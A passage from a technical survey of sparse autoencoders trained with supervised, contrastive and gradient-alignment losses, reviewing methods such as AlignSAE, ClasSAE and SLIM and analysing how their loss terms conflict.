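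A simple example has two classes, with activations (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and a dictionary with a single direction d of length 1. The latent's strength on an activation x is d · x − λ. Reconstruction error is lowest at d = (1, 0), which gives both classes the same strength, so a classifier that sees only the code can't exceed 50% accuracy. Improving the classifier requires a higher strength for the first class and a lower one for the second. The gradient of the strength with respect to d is x, so the two corrections add up to (3, 0.5) − (3, −0.5) = (0, 1). The shared coordinate cancels, and d turns towards the coordinate that separates the classes. At d = (0.98, 0.2), the strengths differ by 0.2, but the average squared reconstruction error (ignoring λ) has risen from 0.25 to about 0.6.

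In an SAE, the encoder computes the code, so a label loss on the code directly changes only the encoder. It affects the decoder indirectly, because reconstruction training fits each decoder direction to the inputs on which its latent is active. The label loss can train the decoder directly only if it is computed after decoding.

### Reserving a latent for each label

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the label loss to the code. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, which give each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Their SAE encodes the activation at the last token of a question about one of these facts. It has 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, one for each relation (kind of fact).

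Training starts with 100 passes over the data to learn reconstruction, followed by 500 with the full loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁‖z‖₁ + λ₂L_align + λ₃L_⊥ + λ₄L_value

- **L_align** is the cross-entropy −log(exp(z_r) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), where r is the relation in the question and the sum covers the reserved latents. If the right latent has a strength of 1 and the other five are at 0, the loss is 1.04. At a strength of 5, it falls to 0.03.
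- **L_⊥** penalises the squared covariance between each reserved latent and each free one.
- **L_value** trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the strength of the right reserved latent alone.

To test whether they could control GPT-2's answers, Yang and colleagues added a multiple of another reserved latent's decoder direction to its activation. A swap succeeds if GPT-2 then gives the correct answer to a different question about the same person. For example, when they asked for Grace Wendy Rivera's work city and added the employer direction, GPT-2 named her employer, Blackstone. At layer 6, 54% of swaps succeeded with a multiple of 1, 85% with 2 and only 23% with 10. (The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the detailed results give 84.7%.) In about three quarters of the failures at a multiple of 2, GPT-2 gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as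 the wrong university.

The next table shows the results without each of the added losses. "Matching" is how often the right reserved latent was the strongest on questions with new wording (chance is 17%). The swap rates are for the best multiple in each case.

| Training | Matching | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91% | 85% |
| No L_align | 17% | 5% |
| No L_⊥ | 69% | 5% |
| No L_value | 17% | 72% |

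The covariance penalty may matter so much because, without it, the free latents can represent the relation and reconstruct that part of the activation by themselves. The reserved latent can still match the label, but its decoder direction has little left to reconstruct, so adding that direction barely affects GPT-2.

The last row is harder to explain, because L_align was still part of the training. Its swaps also needed a multiplier of 100, compared with 2 for the full method. The reported L_value loss after training was about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 3% for the right token. A uniform guess among the dataset's 50 birth cities would score 3.9. The latents therefore seem to represent what the question asks for but contain little information about the answer, although Yang and colleagues say L_value guarantees that each latent predicts both the kind of fact and the fact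 itself.

The first stage of training mainly helps the free latents. Without it, matching on held-out questions rose from 95% to 97%, but the sparsity term was about 13 times as high.

Yang and colleagues also built a version with 91 relations from FB15K, a database of real-world facts. The right latent was the strongest on 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new wording or new people, compared with about 1% by chance. Two relations, with only four and six examples, did noticeably worse. These results show that the matching works with many more labels, but they reported no swaps for this version.

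Guided SAEs, which Härle and colleagues developed around the same time, also tie latents to labelled concepts. Their evaluation, according to Yang and colleagues, relied on a score for how cleanly one latent represents one concept, which is weaker evidence than a swap.

### Adding only the missing concepts

Reserving a latent for every concept is wasteful if the SAE has already learned some of them. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore start from a trained SAE and add latents only for the concepts it lacks. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents and is attached to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that scores how well images and captions match. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, uses the same encoder, so they could test the effect of each latent on LLaVA's answers.

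The method has four steps:

1. Score each latent for interpretability. The score is high if the images that activate the latent are those that CLIP matches to one particular concept.
2. Score each latent for steerability. LLaVA receives a blank white image and a request to describe it in one word, while the latent is set to a high value. The score measures how close the answer is in meaning to the latent's concept.
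3. Remove the latents with the lowest combined scores and freeze the remaining 30,000.
4. Add a latent for each concept on the user's list that the remaining latents don't cover, about 2,200 in this case.

Only 19% of the original latents scored above average on both measures. The SAE also had no latent for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet, the collection of photographs it was trained on.

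The new latents have their own linear encoder and decoder, which train on three losses. A reconstruction loss updates both the encoder and decoder to recover what pruning removed. An interpretability loss uses CLIP's scores for the named concepts in place of human labels, and updates only the encoder so that its output matches those scores.

The steerability loss updates only the decoder. It sends the reconstruction back through the concept encoder and compares the result with the same CLIP scores:

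ĉ = E_c(x̂ − b)

L_steer = the mismatch between ĉ and CLIP's scores

Steering depends on how the decoder changes the activation when a concept's strength changes, so the decoder is the part that needs to improve. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that updating the encoder as well could make it worse at interpreting real inputs. For instance, the encoder could lower the loss by learning to recognise whatever the decoder produces for "mansion", even if that output is nothing like the activation for a photograph of a mansion.

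Across three downstream models, the new SAEs improved interpretability by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. For LLaVA, the steerability test sets every latent except one to zero.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Removed | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added for named concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

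The added latents are the most interpretable but are less steerable than those kept after pruning. The whole rise in average steerability therefore comes from removing weak latents. The comparison puts the added latents at a disadvantage, because pruning kept the others partly for their steerability scores and the added concepts are ones the original SAE had failed to learn. Even so, the added latents' close match with their labels did not produce equally strong control.

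The steerability loss itself improved steerability by only 2.9%. It is computed without LLaVA, so it rewards decoder outputs in which the concept encoder can detect the concept, whether or not they affect LLaVA. Kulkarni and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.06 between steerability scores for 1,329 concepts in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, a model that generates images. The low correlation may be partly because the two models use different versions of CLIP and different layers, but it suggests that a loss computed without the downstream model can't reliably produce steerable latents.

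### Learning which latents belong to which class

Giving each concept one latent makes the concept easy to find, but many concepts share features. Siamese and Persian cats both have whiskers, so separate latents for the two breeds would each have to represent whiskers. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) learns during training which latents serve which classes. The experiments used CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs, with 16,384 latents and 1,000 classes.

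A table M assigns classes to latents. Each entry Mᵢc is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly latent i is linked to class c. A fixed budget limits the sum of all entries to an average of 40 classes per latent. Training can divide this budget unevenly, so one latent may have a single class and another may have many. Without the budget, every latent could be linked to every class, and the table would carry no information.

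For an image x, the score for class c is the share of active latents that have a link to it:

s_c(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Mᵢc

Here k is the number of active latents, and pᵢ is close to 1 if latent i is active and close to 0 otherwise. If four latents are active and three of them link to "Siamese cat", the score for that class is 0.75. The strengths of the latents don't matter, so one very strong latent can't dominate. Latents that link to the class but are inactive on this image don't affect the score, though there may be hundreds of them.

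Because pᵢ changes smoothly near the cut-off between active and inactive latents, the label's error can propagate back to the encoder and change which latents are active. Training therefore adjusts the code and the table together, whereas adjusting only the table would just label an ordinary SAE.

The simplest loss is −s_c for the correct class, but it doesn't penalise high scores for other classes. If all four active latents link to both Siamese and Persian cats, the loss for a Siamese cat is already at its minimum. Stępień and colleagues therefore use a contrastive form:

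L = −log( exp(s_c/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

The sum runs over all classes. The formula resembles InfoNCE, but it compares one image's scores for different classes instead of comparing different examples. With only the two breeds and τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 when both scores are 1. It falls to 0.39 if only one of the four latents also links to Persian cats.

The table below compares two ordinary SAEs with ClasSAE. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, while the standard SAE uses a sparsity penalty. The two versions of ClasSAE differ in how gradients pass through the selection of latents, and the paper recommends the hard version. For classification, the ordinary SAEs use a table of links computed after training. The editing scores measure how much more removing a class's top latents harms a probe for that class than probes for other classes.

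| SAE | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | Editing, 20 latents | Editing, 200 | Editing, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| Standard | 89.9% | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, soft | 93.4% | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, hard | 91.0% | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, soft, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |

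With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance and the SAE explained more of the variance. The real labels, rather than the method's other parts, therefore account for both the class structure and the worse reconstruction. However, the best standard SAE classified images almost as well without seeing any labels during training.

ClasSAE's links were more consistent on new images than those of the ordinary SAEs. Its learned table had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.85, depending on the version, with a table computed independently from held-out images. For the ordinary SAEs, the highest similarity between tables computed from training and held-out images was 0.56.

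The editing scores at 20 latents are poor because removing 20 leaves most of a class's latents in place. ClasSAE has 16,384 latents, each tied to an average of 40 of the 1,000 classes, so an average class has about 655 latents. The code also isn't very sparse, with about 380 active latents for an input of 768 numbers. ClasSAE can therefore separate classes well using groups of latents, but it doesn't give a researcher one latent, or even a handful, that represents a class. The editing tests also don't show an effect on a model's own output, because they use probes and classifiers fitted to the image representations.

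### Labels that include a location

A yes-or-no label doesn't show where in an image a concept appears. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each concept both a score for whether it is present and a mask showing where. A vision-language model supplies the scores, and a segmentation model, which outlines objects in images, supplies the masks.

They train the concept encoder first, then freeze it and train a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the scores and masks. Last, they train free latents to reconstruct what remains. This order protects the named concepts because the free latents can't take over information before the concept encoder has learned it. AlignSAE uses a covariance penalty for the same purpose.

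In the photographs of celebrities, the concepts were all facial features. The reconstruction error was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high on the background as on the face, so the concept latents represented the face more accurately. The ratio was about 1 for an earlier method trained only on whether each concept was present.

Ding and colleagues also tried to correct an image classifier's mistakes about gender. For the misclassified photographs, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" on images of men and lowered them on images of women, then passed the new activation to the classifier. This corrected many of the errors. However, both concepts are strongly associated with gender, and the experiment didn't test concepts that should make no difference. It shows that the classifier responds to the edit, but not that the original scores for these concepts caused the mistakes.

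### Whose concept is it?

As with matched pairs, a latent can match a label perfectly even if the model never uses the concept. A flexible encoder can also work out the label itself from other information in the activation. The latent would then represent something the autoencoder computed but the model did not.

A linear encoder limits which labels a single latent can match. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 if the text mentions a knife and 0 otherwise, another is 1 if it mentions food and 0 otherwise, and the label marks texts that mention exactly one of them. Thresholding a weighted sum of the two coordinates cannot give this label. A linear encoder can match it with one latent only if the model has already combined the two coordinates, whereas an encoder with a hidden layer could combine them itself. AlignSAE, ClasSAE and the concept bottleneck SAE all apply a single linear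 layer before their activation functions.

But a linear encoder can still do some computation. If the label marked texts that mention a knife, food or both, the encoder could detect them by adding the two coordinates. Yang and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They say their results show that the concept information is linearly accessible in GPT-2, but that the match between one relation and one latent comes from the supervision and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises that information.

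Rewording the questions tests whether the latent depends on particular phrases. AlignSAE trained on questions such as "Where did she go to college?" and still matched 91% of reworded questions, such as "What is her alma mater?" This makes simple memorisation unlikely, but the test wasn't very demanding because it left out many indirect paraphrases that GPT-2 couldn't answer.

ClasSAE uses shuffled labels to address the concern that a large enough encoder could fit any labels. When the labels were random, the encoder could not find structure that carried over to new images. This suggests that the real classes correspond to something in CLIP's representations, but it does not show that any downstream model uses it.

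Interventions come closest to answering the objection. In AlignSAE's swaps, the direction for "university" is the same for every person, so it can't contain the name of anyone's university. When GPT-2 gives the right university, its later layers must have used the direction to retrieve that fact. A latent that only matched the label would be unlikely to have this effect 85% of the time.

The same paper also has the clearest example of latents that reliably identify a label but give little control over the model's answer. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two-step questions of the form "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 relations. At both steps, the latent reserved for the correct relation was always the strongest. Yet at most 7.86% of swaps changed the answer as intended, compared with about 1.5–2.7% for an ordinary SAE. A linear probe identified the relation with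 nearly 100% accuracy but was worse than AlignSAE at changing the answer.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on information spread over many earlier tokens, so changing one activation can't redirect the whole computation. The relation is also written out in the question. GPT-2 may read it from there, while the SAE finds a copy of it in an activation that matters much less.

The order of events during GPT-2's training also fits the objection. The reserved latents matched the relations well before GPT-2 could answer new two-step questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 organising the concepts first and learning to use them only later. If so, for part of training an SAE could have found a neat latent for each relation even though GPT-2 didn't yet use the relations properly.

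### What gets lost when concepts need names

Most of these methods keep free latents so that researchers can still discover features nobody thought to label. Ding and colleagues inspected the 36 free latents in their SAE by hand and found some meaningful ones. But the labelled concepts affect what the free latents can learn. In AlignSAE's biographies, each employer has a headquarters city, so employer and work city go together. GPT-2 might use one feature for any question about someone's job. A free latent for that feature would be active along with the reserved latents for employer and work city, and the covariance penalty would discourage this overlap. The SAE would then represent employer and work city as separate concepts, even though the model uses one feature for both.

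Pruning low-scoring latents can also remove useful ones. Kulkarni and colleagues measure interpretability against a list of named concepts, so a latent with a clear meaning can score badly if its concept isn't on the list. In their original SAE, 25% of the latents had below-average interpretability but above-average steerability. Some of these may represent mixtures of features, but others could represent real features missing from the list. Among latents with low steerability, removing one with low interpretability raised reconstruction error about 11 times as much as removing one with high interpretability.

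Mistakes in the labels become part of the dictionary too. If CLIP confuses two concepts, a latent trained on CLIP's scores will learn the same confusion, and an evaluation that also uses CLIP may miss it. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated their interpretability test with several other image-and-text models and still found an improvement, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. Ding and colleagues warn that noisy labels could impose the wrong interpretation on the model under study. Their masks work best for things with a definite location, such as a beard, and are hard to apply to texture or abstract ideas.

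The need to name concepts is most limiting when researchers want to explain an unexpected behaviour, because nobody has yet named the concepts that led to it. Researchers can label the behaviour itself, for example by marking which prompts a model refused, but a latent trained on that label identifies refusals without showing which concepts led to them.

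## How are the losses combined, and where do they conflict?

Most task-oriented SAEs add one or two kinds of task loss to the reconstruction and sparsity losses. In *SLIM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined predictive, contrastive and gradient-alignment losses in one SAE to steer language models that edit molecules. Such a model receives a molecule written as a string of characters and a request, such as raising its molecular weight, and writes a changed version. Many of its edits leave the property unchanged or make it worse.

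The SAE takes activations from one layer of the editing model. The team fitted ridge regressions at every layer and chose the one where the regressions predicted the molecules' properties best. The SAE trains on 50,000 molecules and has about 33,000 latents for the larger models. Software supplies the values of eight properties for each molecule, so nobody has to label the molecules by hand.

### The full objective

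The loss has five terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_s‖z‖₁ + λ_p L_pred + λ_c L_con + λ_g L_grad

Each property has its own list of learned weights, one per latent, which the paper calls an importance gate. Multiplying the code by this list gives a gated code that emphasises the latents relevant to that property. The three task losses work as follows:

- **L_pred** is the squared error of a small network that predicts the property's value from the gated code.
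- **L_con** is an InfoNCE loss with a temperature of 0.07. The quarter of the batch with the highest values supplies the anchors and positives, and the quarter with the lowest values supplies the negatives.
- **L_grad** is 1 − cos(d̂, d), where d is a gradient direction for the property and d̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.

Zhang and colleagues computed d from 5,000 pairs, each made up of a molecule and an improved version of it. For each pair, they took the gradient of the improved version's log probability with respect to the activation, averaged it over tokens and scaled it to length 1. The mean over all pairs is d. The SAE encodes d as if it were an activation, keeps the 200 strongest latents and decodes them. This method requires only that some combination of latents can rebuild d, whereas an angle penalty applies to each decoder direction. It needs no second derivatives, because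 d stays fixed during training.

After training, the team scales the reconstruction d̂ to length 1 and uses it as the steering vector, so the gradient term trains the SAE directly for that use.

| Term | Weight | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | Encoder, decoder |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | Encoder |
| Predictive | 0.1 | Encoder, gates, prediction networks |
| Contrastive | 0.1 | Encoder, gates |
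| Gradient alignment | 0.5 | Encoder, decoder |

One training step looks like this:

```
x, y = batch of activations and their property values
z = encode(x)
loss = squared_error(x, decode(z)) + 0.001 * sum(z)
for each property p:
    zp = gate[p] * z
    loss += (0.1 / 8) * squared_error(predict[p](zp), y[p])
    loss += (0.1 / 8) * info_nce(zp, top and bottom quarter by y[p])
    d_hat = decode(top_200(encode(d[p])))    # without the offset
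    loss += 0.5 * (1 - cosine(d_hat, d[p]))
update encoder, decoder, gates and prediction networks
rescale each decoder direction to length 1
```

The predictive and contrastive terms are averages over the eight properties, while the gradient term is a sum, so its weight for a single property is 40 times theirs. The gradient term is also the only task term that updates the decoder directly. The formula for the steering vector doesn't include the gates, so the predictive and contrastive terms can affect steering only by changing the encoder, which in turn changes what the decoder learns.

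### What happened without the gradient term

Zhang and colleagues tested the steering vectors on 500 molecules, with five attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of molecules for which at least one attempt improved the property and produced a molecule loosely similar to the original, averaged over the eight properties. In the strict column, the new molecule had to be much more similar to the original.

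| Steering vector | DrugAssist | Mistral | Mistral, strict | MolGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 52.9 | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Random direction | 54.2 | 71.1 | 39.9 | – |
| Gradient through an ordinary SAE | 55.7 | 78.1 | 45.7 | – |
| Gradient through an SAE without L_grad | – | 72.8 | 40.9 | 66.1 |
| Gradient through the full SAE | 62.1 | 81.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |

The full SAE has the highest average in every column, but on Mistral even a random vector raises the score by 18 points, perhaps because any disturbance makes the five attempts more varied. The strict score is more informative here, since the random vector barely changes it.

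Without the gradient term, the SAE steered Mistral worse than an ordinary SAE did, and only slightly better than a random vector. For hydrogen bond acceptors, one of the count properties, success fell to 38.4%, compared with 49.4% for no steering and 55.4% for the ordinary SAE. On this model, the predictive and contrastive terms made steering worse unless the gradient term was also included. They may have changed the encoder in ways that suit real activations but distort how it encodes a gradient.

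The three task losses can be combined in eight ways, and the Mistral results cover three: no task losses, all three, and all but the gradient term. The most useful missing run is an SAE trained with only reconstruction, sparsity and the gradient term. It might steer as well as the full version, which would mean the other two losses add nothing to steering. The ordinary SAE is described as trained on reconstruction only. If that is literally true, it lacks the sparsity penalty as well as the task losses.

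Zhang and colleagues also report no comparison with steering along the original gradient direction. The gradient term is zero when the SAE returns that direction unchanged, so an SAE that satisfied it perfectly would be unnecessary for steering. The vectors from the ordinary and full SAEs had a cosine below 0.12 on Mistral and below 0.05 on DrugAssist, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the task losses reorganised the dictionary. But if the full SAE rebuilds the gradient well, the low cosines mean that the ordinary one hardly rebuilds it at all. Fixing that for eight directions might require changing only a small part of a dictionary with 33,000 latents.

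### Prediction against contrast

The predictive and contrastive losses can conflict for molecules on the same side of the contrast. Suppose two molecules with weights of 500 and 700 are both in the top quarter. The contrastive loss is lower when their codes are similar, but the predictor needs different codes to predict their different weights. If the SAE gives them the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), prediction is easy but the contrastive loss is high.

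The codes (5, 0) and (7, 0) satisfy both losses, because the cosine does not depend on a code's strength. Together, the losses therefore favour a latent whose strength rises with the property. In DrugAssist, one latent had a rank correlation of 0.93 with molecular weight. The best latents for hydrogen bond donors and for binding to a dopamine receptor reached only 0.32, and the same latent was the best match for both the number of rotatable bonds and the ease of synthesis. Zhang and colleagues do not report these figures for an ordinary SAE, which might also have a latent for a property as basic as molecular weight.

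### Reconstruction against the gradient

The conflict between reconstruction and a gradient penalty is easiest to see with a single latent. As an illustration, suppose every activation lies along the positive half of one axis, with a mean square of 1, and the gradient of the output lies along a perpendicular axis. The latent's decoder direction has length 1 and makes an angle θ with the data. The best reconstruction along that direction leaves an average squared error of sin²θ. Adding a penalty on the angle between the direction and the gradient gives

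L(θ) = sin²θ + λ(1 − sin θ)

The slope is cos θ (2 sin θ − λ), so for λ below 2 the loss is lowest where sin θ = λ/2.

| λ | Best angle | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14° | 0.06 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 49° | 0.56 |
| 2 or more | 90° | 1 |

The direction's cosine with the gradient rises in proportion to λ, but the reconstruction loss rises with λ², so a small λ improves alignment with little increase in reconstruction loss. At λ = 2 and above, the direction follows the gradient entirely. This minimizes the alignment penalty but leaves the latent dead, because its direction is perpendicular to every activation and its strength is therefore always zero.

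With a second latent, so that there is one on each axis, the SAE can reconstruct the data perfectly and also rebuild the gradient. This would remove the conflict in SLIM's version of the loss, which would be zero, but a penalty on every decoder direction would still pull the first latent away from the data. The second latent would also never be active on a real input, and SLIM's gradient term doesn't rule this out because it tests the SAE only on gradient directions. Real activations usually vary a little along the gradient too, which makes the conflict milder than in this example.

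### Choosing the weights

The effect of a loss's weight depends on the size of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by 10, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 while a cosine penalty stays the same, so a weight of 1 on the cosine penalty has the effect that 0.01 had before. Zhang and colleagues list one set of weights for four models and for layers from 3 to 14. Unless the activations have similar sizes in all four models, the balance between the losses differs from one SAE to the next.

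One remedy is to scale each term by the size of its gradient with respect to the SAE's shared weights:

λᵢ = rᵢ ‖∇L_rec‖ / ‖∇Lᵢ‖

Here rᵢ is the desired strength relative to reconstruction, and training treats λᵢ as a constant on each batch. Karvonen's finetuning method is simpler and equalises the losses themselves. This can give a misleading weight to a contrastive loss, because much of that loss may be impossible to remove, as in the earlier example with 1,000 pairs of tokens. Scaling by gradients avoids this problem but needs an upper limit on the weight, because a nearly satisfied term has a tiny gradient and would otherwise get an enormous weight.

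Gradients of equal size can still point in opposite directions. At 30 degrees in the example above, the reconstruction gradient exactly cancels the penalty gradient. Researchers can check whether two losses conflict by tracking the cosine between their gradients during training, which takes little extra compute if they already compute each gradient separately.

How strong a task term has to be depends on what the feature costs the rest of the dictionary. Zehavi and colleagues write the reconstruction loss, for components that are uncorrelated, as

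L_rec = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

where Eⱼ is the average squared size of component j and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. Suppose the target holds 1% of the total and the background 99%. If capturing the target completely means capturing three percentage points less of the background, reconstruction gains 0.01 and loses about 0.03. The task terms then have to reward the target by at least 0.02 to make the change worthwhile. A much larger weight risks further damage to the background without capturing any more of the target.

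Some designs give the losses different things to control, so the losses need less careful balancing. Zehavi and colleagues split the code into two parts for this reason. ClasSAE's class score doesn't depend on how strongly the latents activate, so according to Stępień and colleagues it doesn't conflict with reconstruction over those strengths. The two can still conflict over which latents to activate, which may be why real labels made ClasSAE's reconstruction worse.

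A constraint that every latent can meet doesn't need a weight at all. Brzozowski and Chung build theirs into the encoder. If u is a latent's decoder direction, with length 1, and a is a freely trained vector, the encoder weights are

v = a + (1 − u · a)u

so that u · v is always 1. The same approach wouldn't work for the gradient, since the decoder directions can't all line up with it.

Sometimes no weight helps, as O'Neill and Bui found with their contrastive loss.

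### When to add each term

Staged training begins with reconstruction and adds the task losses later. A warm-up adds them gradually:

λ(t) = λ_max · min(1, t/T)

where t is the training step and T is the length of the warm-up. At the start, the dictionary is random, so a strong task loss would organise latents that don't yet represent anything.

The one-latent example suggests another reason to start with a low λ. If λ begins above 2, the decoder direction can turn all the way to the gradient, at 90 degrees, where both losses have a slope of zero. Lowering λ to 1 afterwards wouldn't bring the direction back to 30 degrees unless something else disturbed it.

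There is little evidence that introducing the losses in stages helps. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction stage in AlignSAE mainly helped the free latents, not the labelled ones. Karvonen successfully added an output loss late in training, which is more favourable evidence, but that loss mostly seemed to make a small correction. A task loss meant to create new latents may need more time. Zhang and colleagues describe training SLIM in a single stage of 50 passes over the data with fixed loss weights, so it is unknown whether a schedule would have helped.

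### When alignment merges two features

Models such as CLIP represent an image and its caption in the same space, but an SAE trained on both often uses separate latents for the same concept in images and in text. Some researchers add an alignment loss that pushes the concept onto one latent. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that this loss can damage the dictionary because the two latents' directions often differ. In one pair of latents for baseball, activation strengths on matching images and captions had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between the latents' directions was only 0.58.

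They prove what happens with a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of ρ. One of the losses they analyse penalises

λ Σⱼ √(zⱼ(image)² + zⱼ(text)²)

which is lower when the image and text share a latent than when they use two. Suppose the concept always has a strength of 1 and ρ is 0.5, so the directions are 60 degrees apart. The best SAE then depends on λ:

| λ | Best solution | Reconstruction loss for each |
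|---|---|---|
| Below 0.64 | Two latents, one for each direction | 0 |
| 0.65 to 1.22 | One latent, halfway between the directions | 0.25 |
| Above 1.23 | No active latent | 1 |

The merged direction is 30 degrees from each original, so its reconstruction loss matches the one in the gradient example. As λ rises, the best solution jumps from two latents to one and then to none, whereas in the gradient example the direction turns gradually. Another loss, which rewards the product of the image and text strengths, merges the latents when λ is above 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or 0.67 in this case, but doesn't switch them off.

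The proofs cover one concept and a simplified SAE that activates one latent at a time. They also identify the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not reach. An SAE that has already learned two separate latents might keep them even above the threshold. In tests on synthetic data with many concepts, though, raising the weight on the first loss eventually damaged both feature recovery and alignment.

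Lee and colleagues instead leave alignment out of training. They train one SAE on images and another on text, then match the latents whose strengths are most correlated on paired examples. Matching changes only the order of the latents, so it can't harm reconstruction. With the same total number of parameters, their method ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 7.1% for the better of the two alignment losses, and had lower reconstruction error. The alignment loss did slightly better at classifying ImageNet photographs, at 26.6% against 25.1%.

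These results concern alignment between images and text, not between latents and a model's output, and the exact thresholds depend on the formulas. But a contrastive loss on a task-oriented SAE can create a similar conflict. If a model represents "refuse because of violence" and "refuse because of privacy" along different directions, treating all refusals as positives pushes the SAE to give them the same code. Once the contrastive loss has enough weight, the SAE could merge the two directions into one that reconstructs neither well. Evaluating the SAE at several weights would make a sudden change easier to spot.

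### Success on one measure without the others

An SAE can also do well on one loss while failing a closely related goal. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in pairs of SAEs attached to different vision models, and separates two meanings of alignment. Translation means decoding one model's code with the other model's dictionary gives the other model's activation. Consistency means both SAEs give the same image the same code. Each property implies the other if reconstruction is perfect and the decoders never map two different codes to the same activation.

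They built a benchmark, InterVenchA, that scores the two separately and also scores the quality of each SAE's own concepts, partly by intervening on the latents. The table shows the results for different training losses.

| Losses | Concept quality | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.913 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| With translation | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| With consistency | 0.576 | 0.055 | 0.602 |
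| With both | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Training for translation gave little consistency. Training for consistency gave almost no translation and cut concept quality from 0.913 to 0.576. One likely reason for the drop in quality is that two codes are easier to match when they contain less information. Adding the translation loss restored most of the quality, presumably because a code has to be informative for the other model's decoder to use it.

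Because of this interaction, removing one term at a time doesn't show how each term affects concept quality by itself. Translation improves quality by limiting the damage that the consistency loss does. Removing translation from the combined loss lowers quality by 0.26, but adding it to reconstruction alone also lowers quality slightly. Dhimoila and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of their losses, and SLIM lacks this kind of test. Testing every combination of three task losses would take eight SAEs for each random seed, and SLIM's SAEs take only about 30 minutes each to train.

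CoSAE starts from a six-term loss. Three terms cover reconstruction, translation and consistency. Two more are versions of translation and consistency that compare whole distributions of activations or codes, so they don't need matching pairs. The sixth translates an activation to the other model and back and penalises the difference. CoSAE worked best without this sixth term. The round-trip score was also a poor guide to alignment, since training for translation raised the translation score from 0.018 to 0.728 but lowered the round-trip score from 0.56 to 0.12. With the other five terms and only one matching pair in 1,000, CoSAE scored 0.893 for concept quality, 0.738 for translation and 0.795 for consistency.

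As with the image and text proofs, the alignment here is between representations, and none of these scores measures a latent's effect on a model's output. The warning still applies to task-oriented SAEs, although the specific pairs of losses don't carry over, because predicting a label, separating two groups and preserving a gradient are at least as different from one another as translation and consistency. An evaluation of a combined loss should therefore score each goal separately, with another score for steering or ablation.

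### Collapse, dead latents and reconstruction

Some task losses can be minimized by codes that discard almost all other information. Suppose an SAE gives every molecule in the top quarter the code (1, 0) and every molecule in the bottom quarter the code (0, 1). The contrastive loss is then at its minimum, and a classifier can separate the groups perfectly. But the decoder can produce only two activations, one for each group, so the reconstructions lose every difference within a group.

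The reconstruction loss prevents this kind of collapse by penalising the SAE for losing those differences. It also ties the decoder directions to real activations. Without it, SLIM's decoder would learn from only eight gradient directions, and nothing would constrain where most of its 33,000 latents point. Deshpande's probe-based loss also needs the reconstruction loss to rule out rotated activations. Gao and colleagues found a relationship between squared error and damage to predictions, which is another reason to keep the reconstruction loss, at least when the SAE has to preserve the model's general behaviour.

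Another protection is to put a small network between the code and the contrastive loss. *DAWN* (2026) does this so that the encoder keeps information that the loss would otherwise discard. Its task is to make a walking robot's internal state less sensitive to noisy depth images. SLIM's appendix describes a similar network that reduces each gated code to 128 numbers, although the formula in the main text uses the gated code directly.

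This protection has a drawback for an SAE. The extra network can separate the two groups by itself, even if their codes use the same latents. Its output can also contain negative numbers, so two groups no longer need separate latents to be completely dissimilar. The contrastive loss then puts less pressure on the latents, which researchers want to interpret and ablate.

Dead latents are a separate problem, because they waste capacity even when the losses are low. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, an SAE with too few working latents has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are close together whether or not they represent the same concept. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that asks inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed:

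L_aux = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

where ê is the reconstruction of the error from inactive latents alone. This gives them a gradient again. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses a version of it in SAEs for robot control models, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives its auxiliary loss for dead latents a weight of 1.

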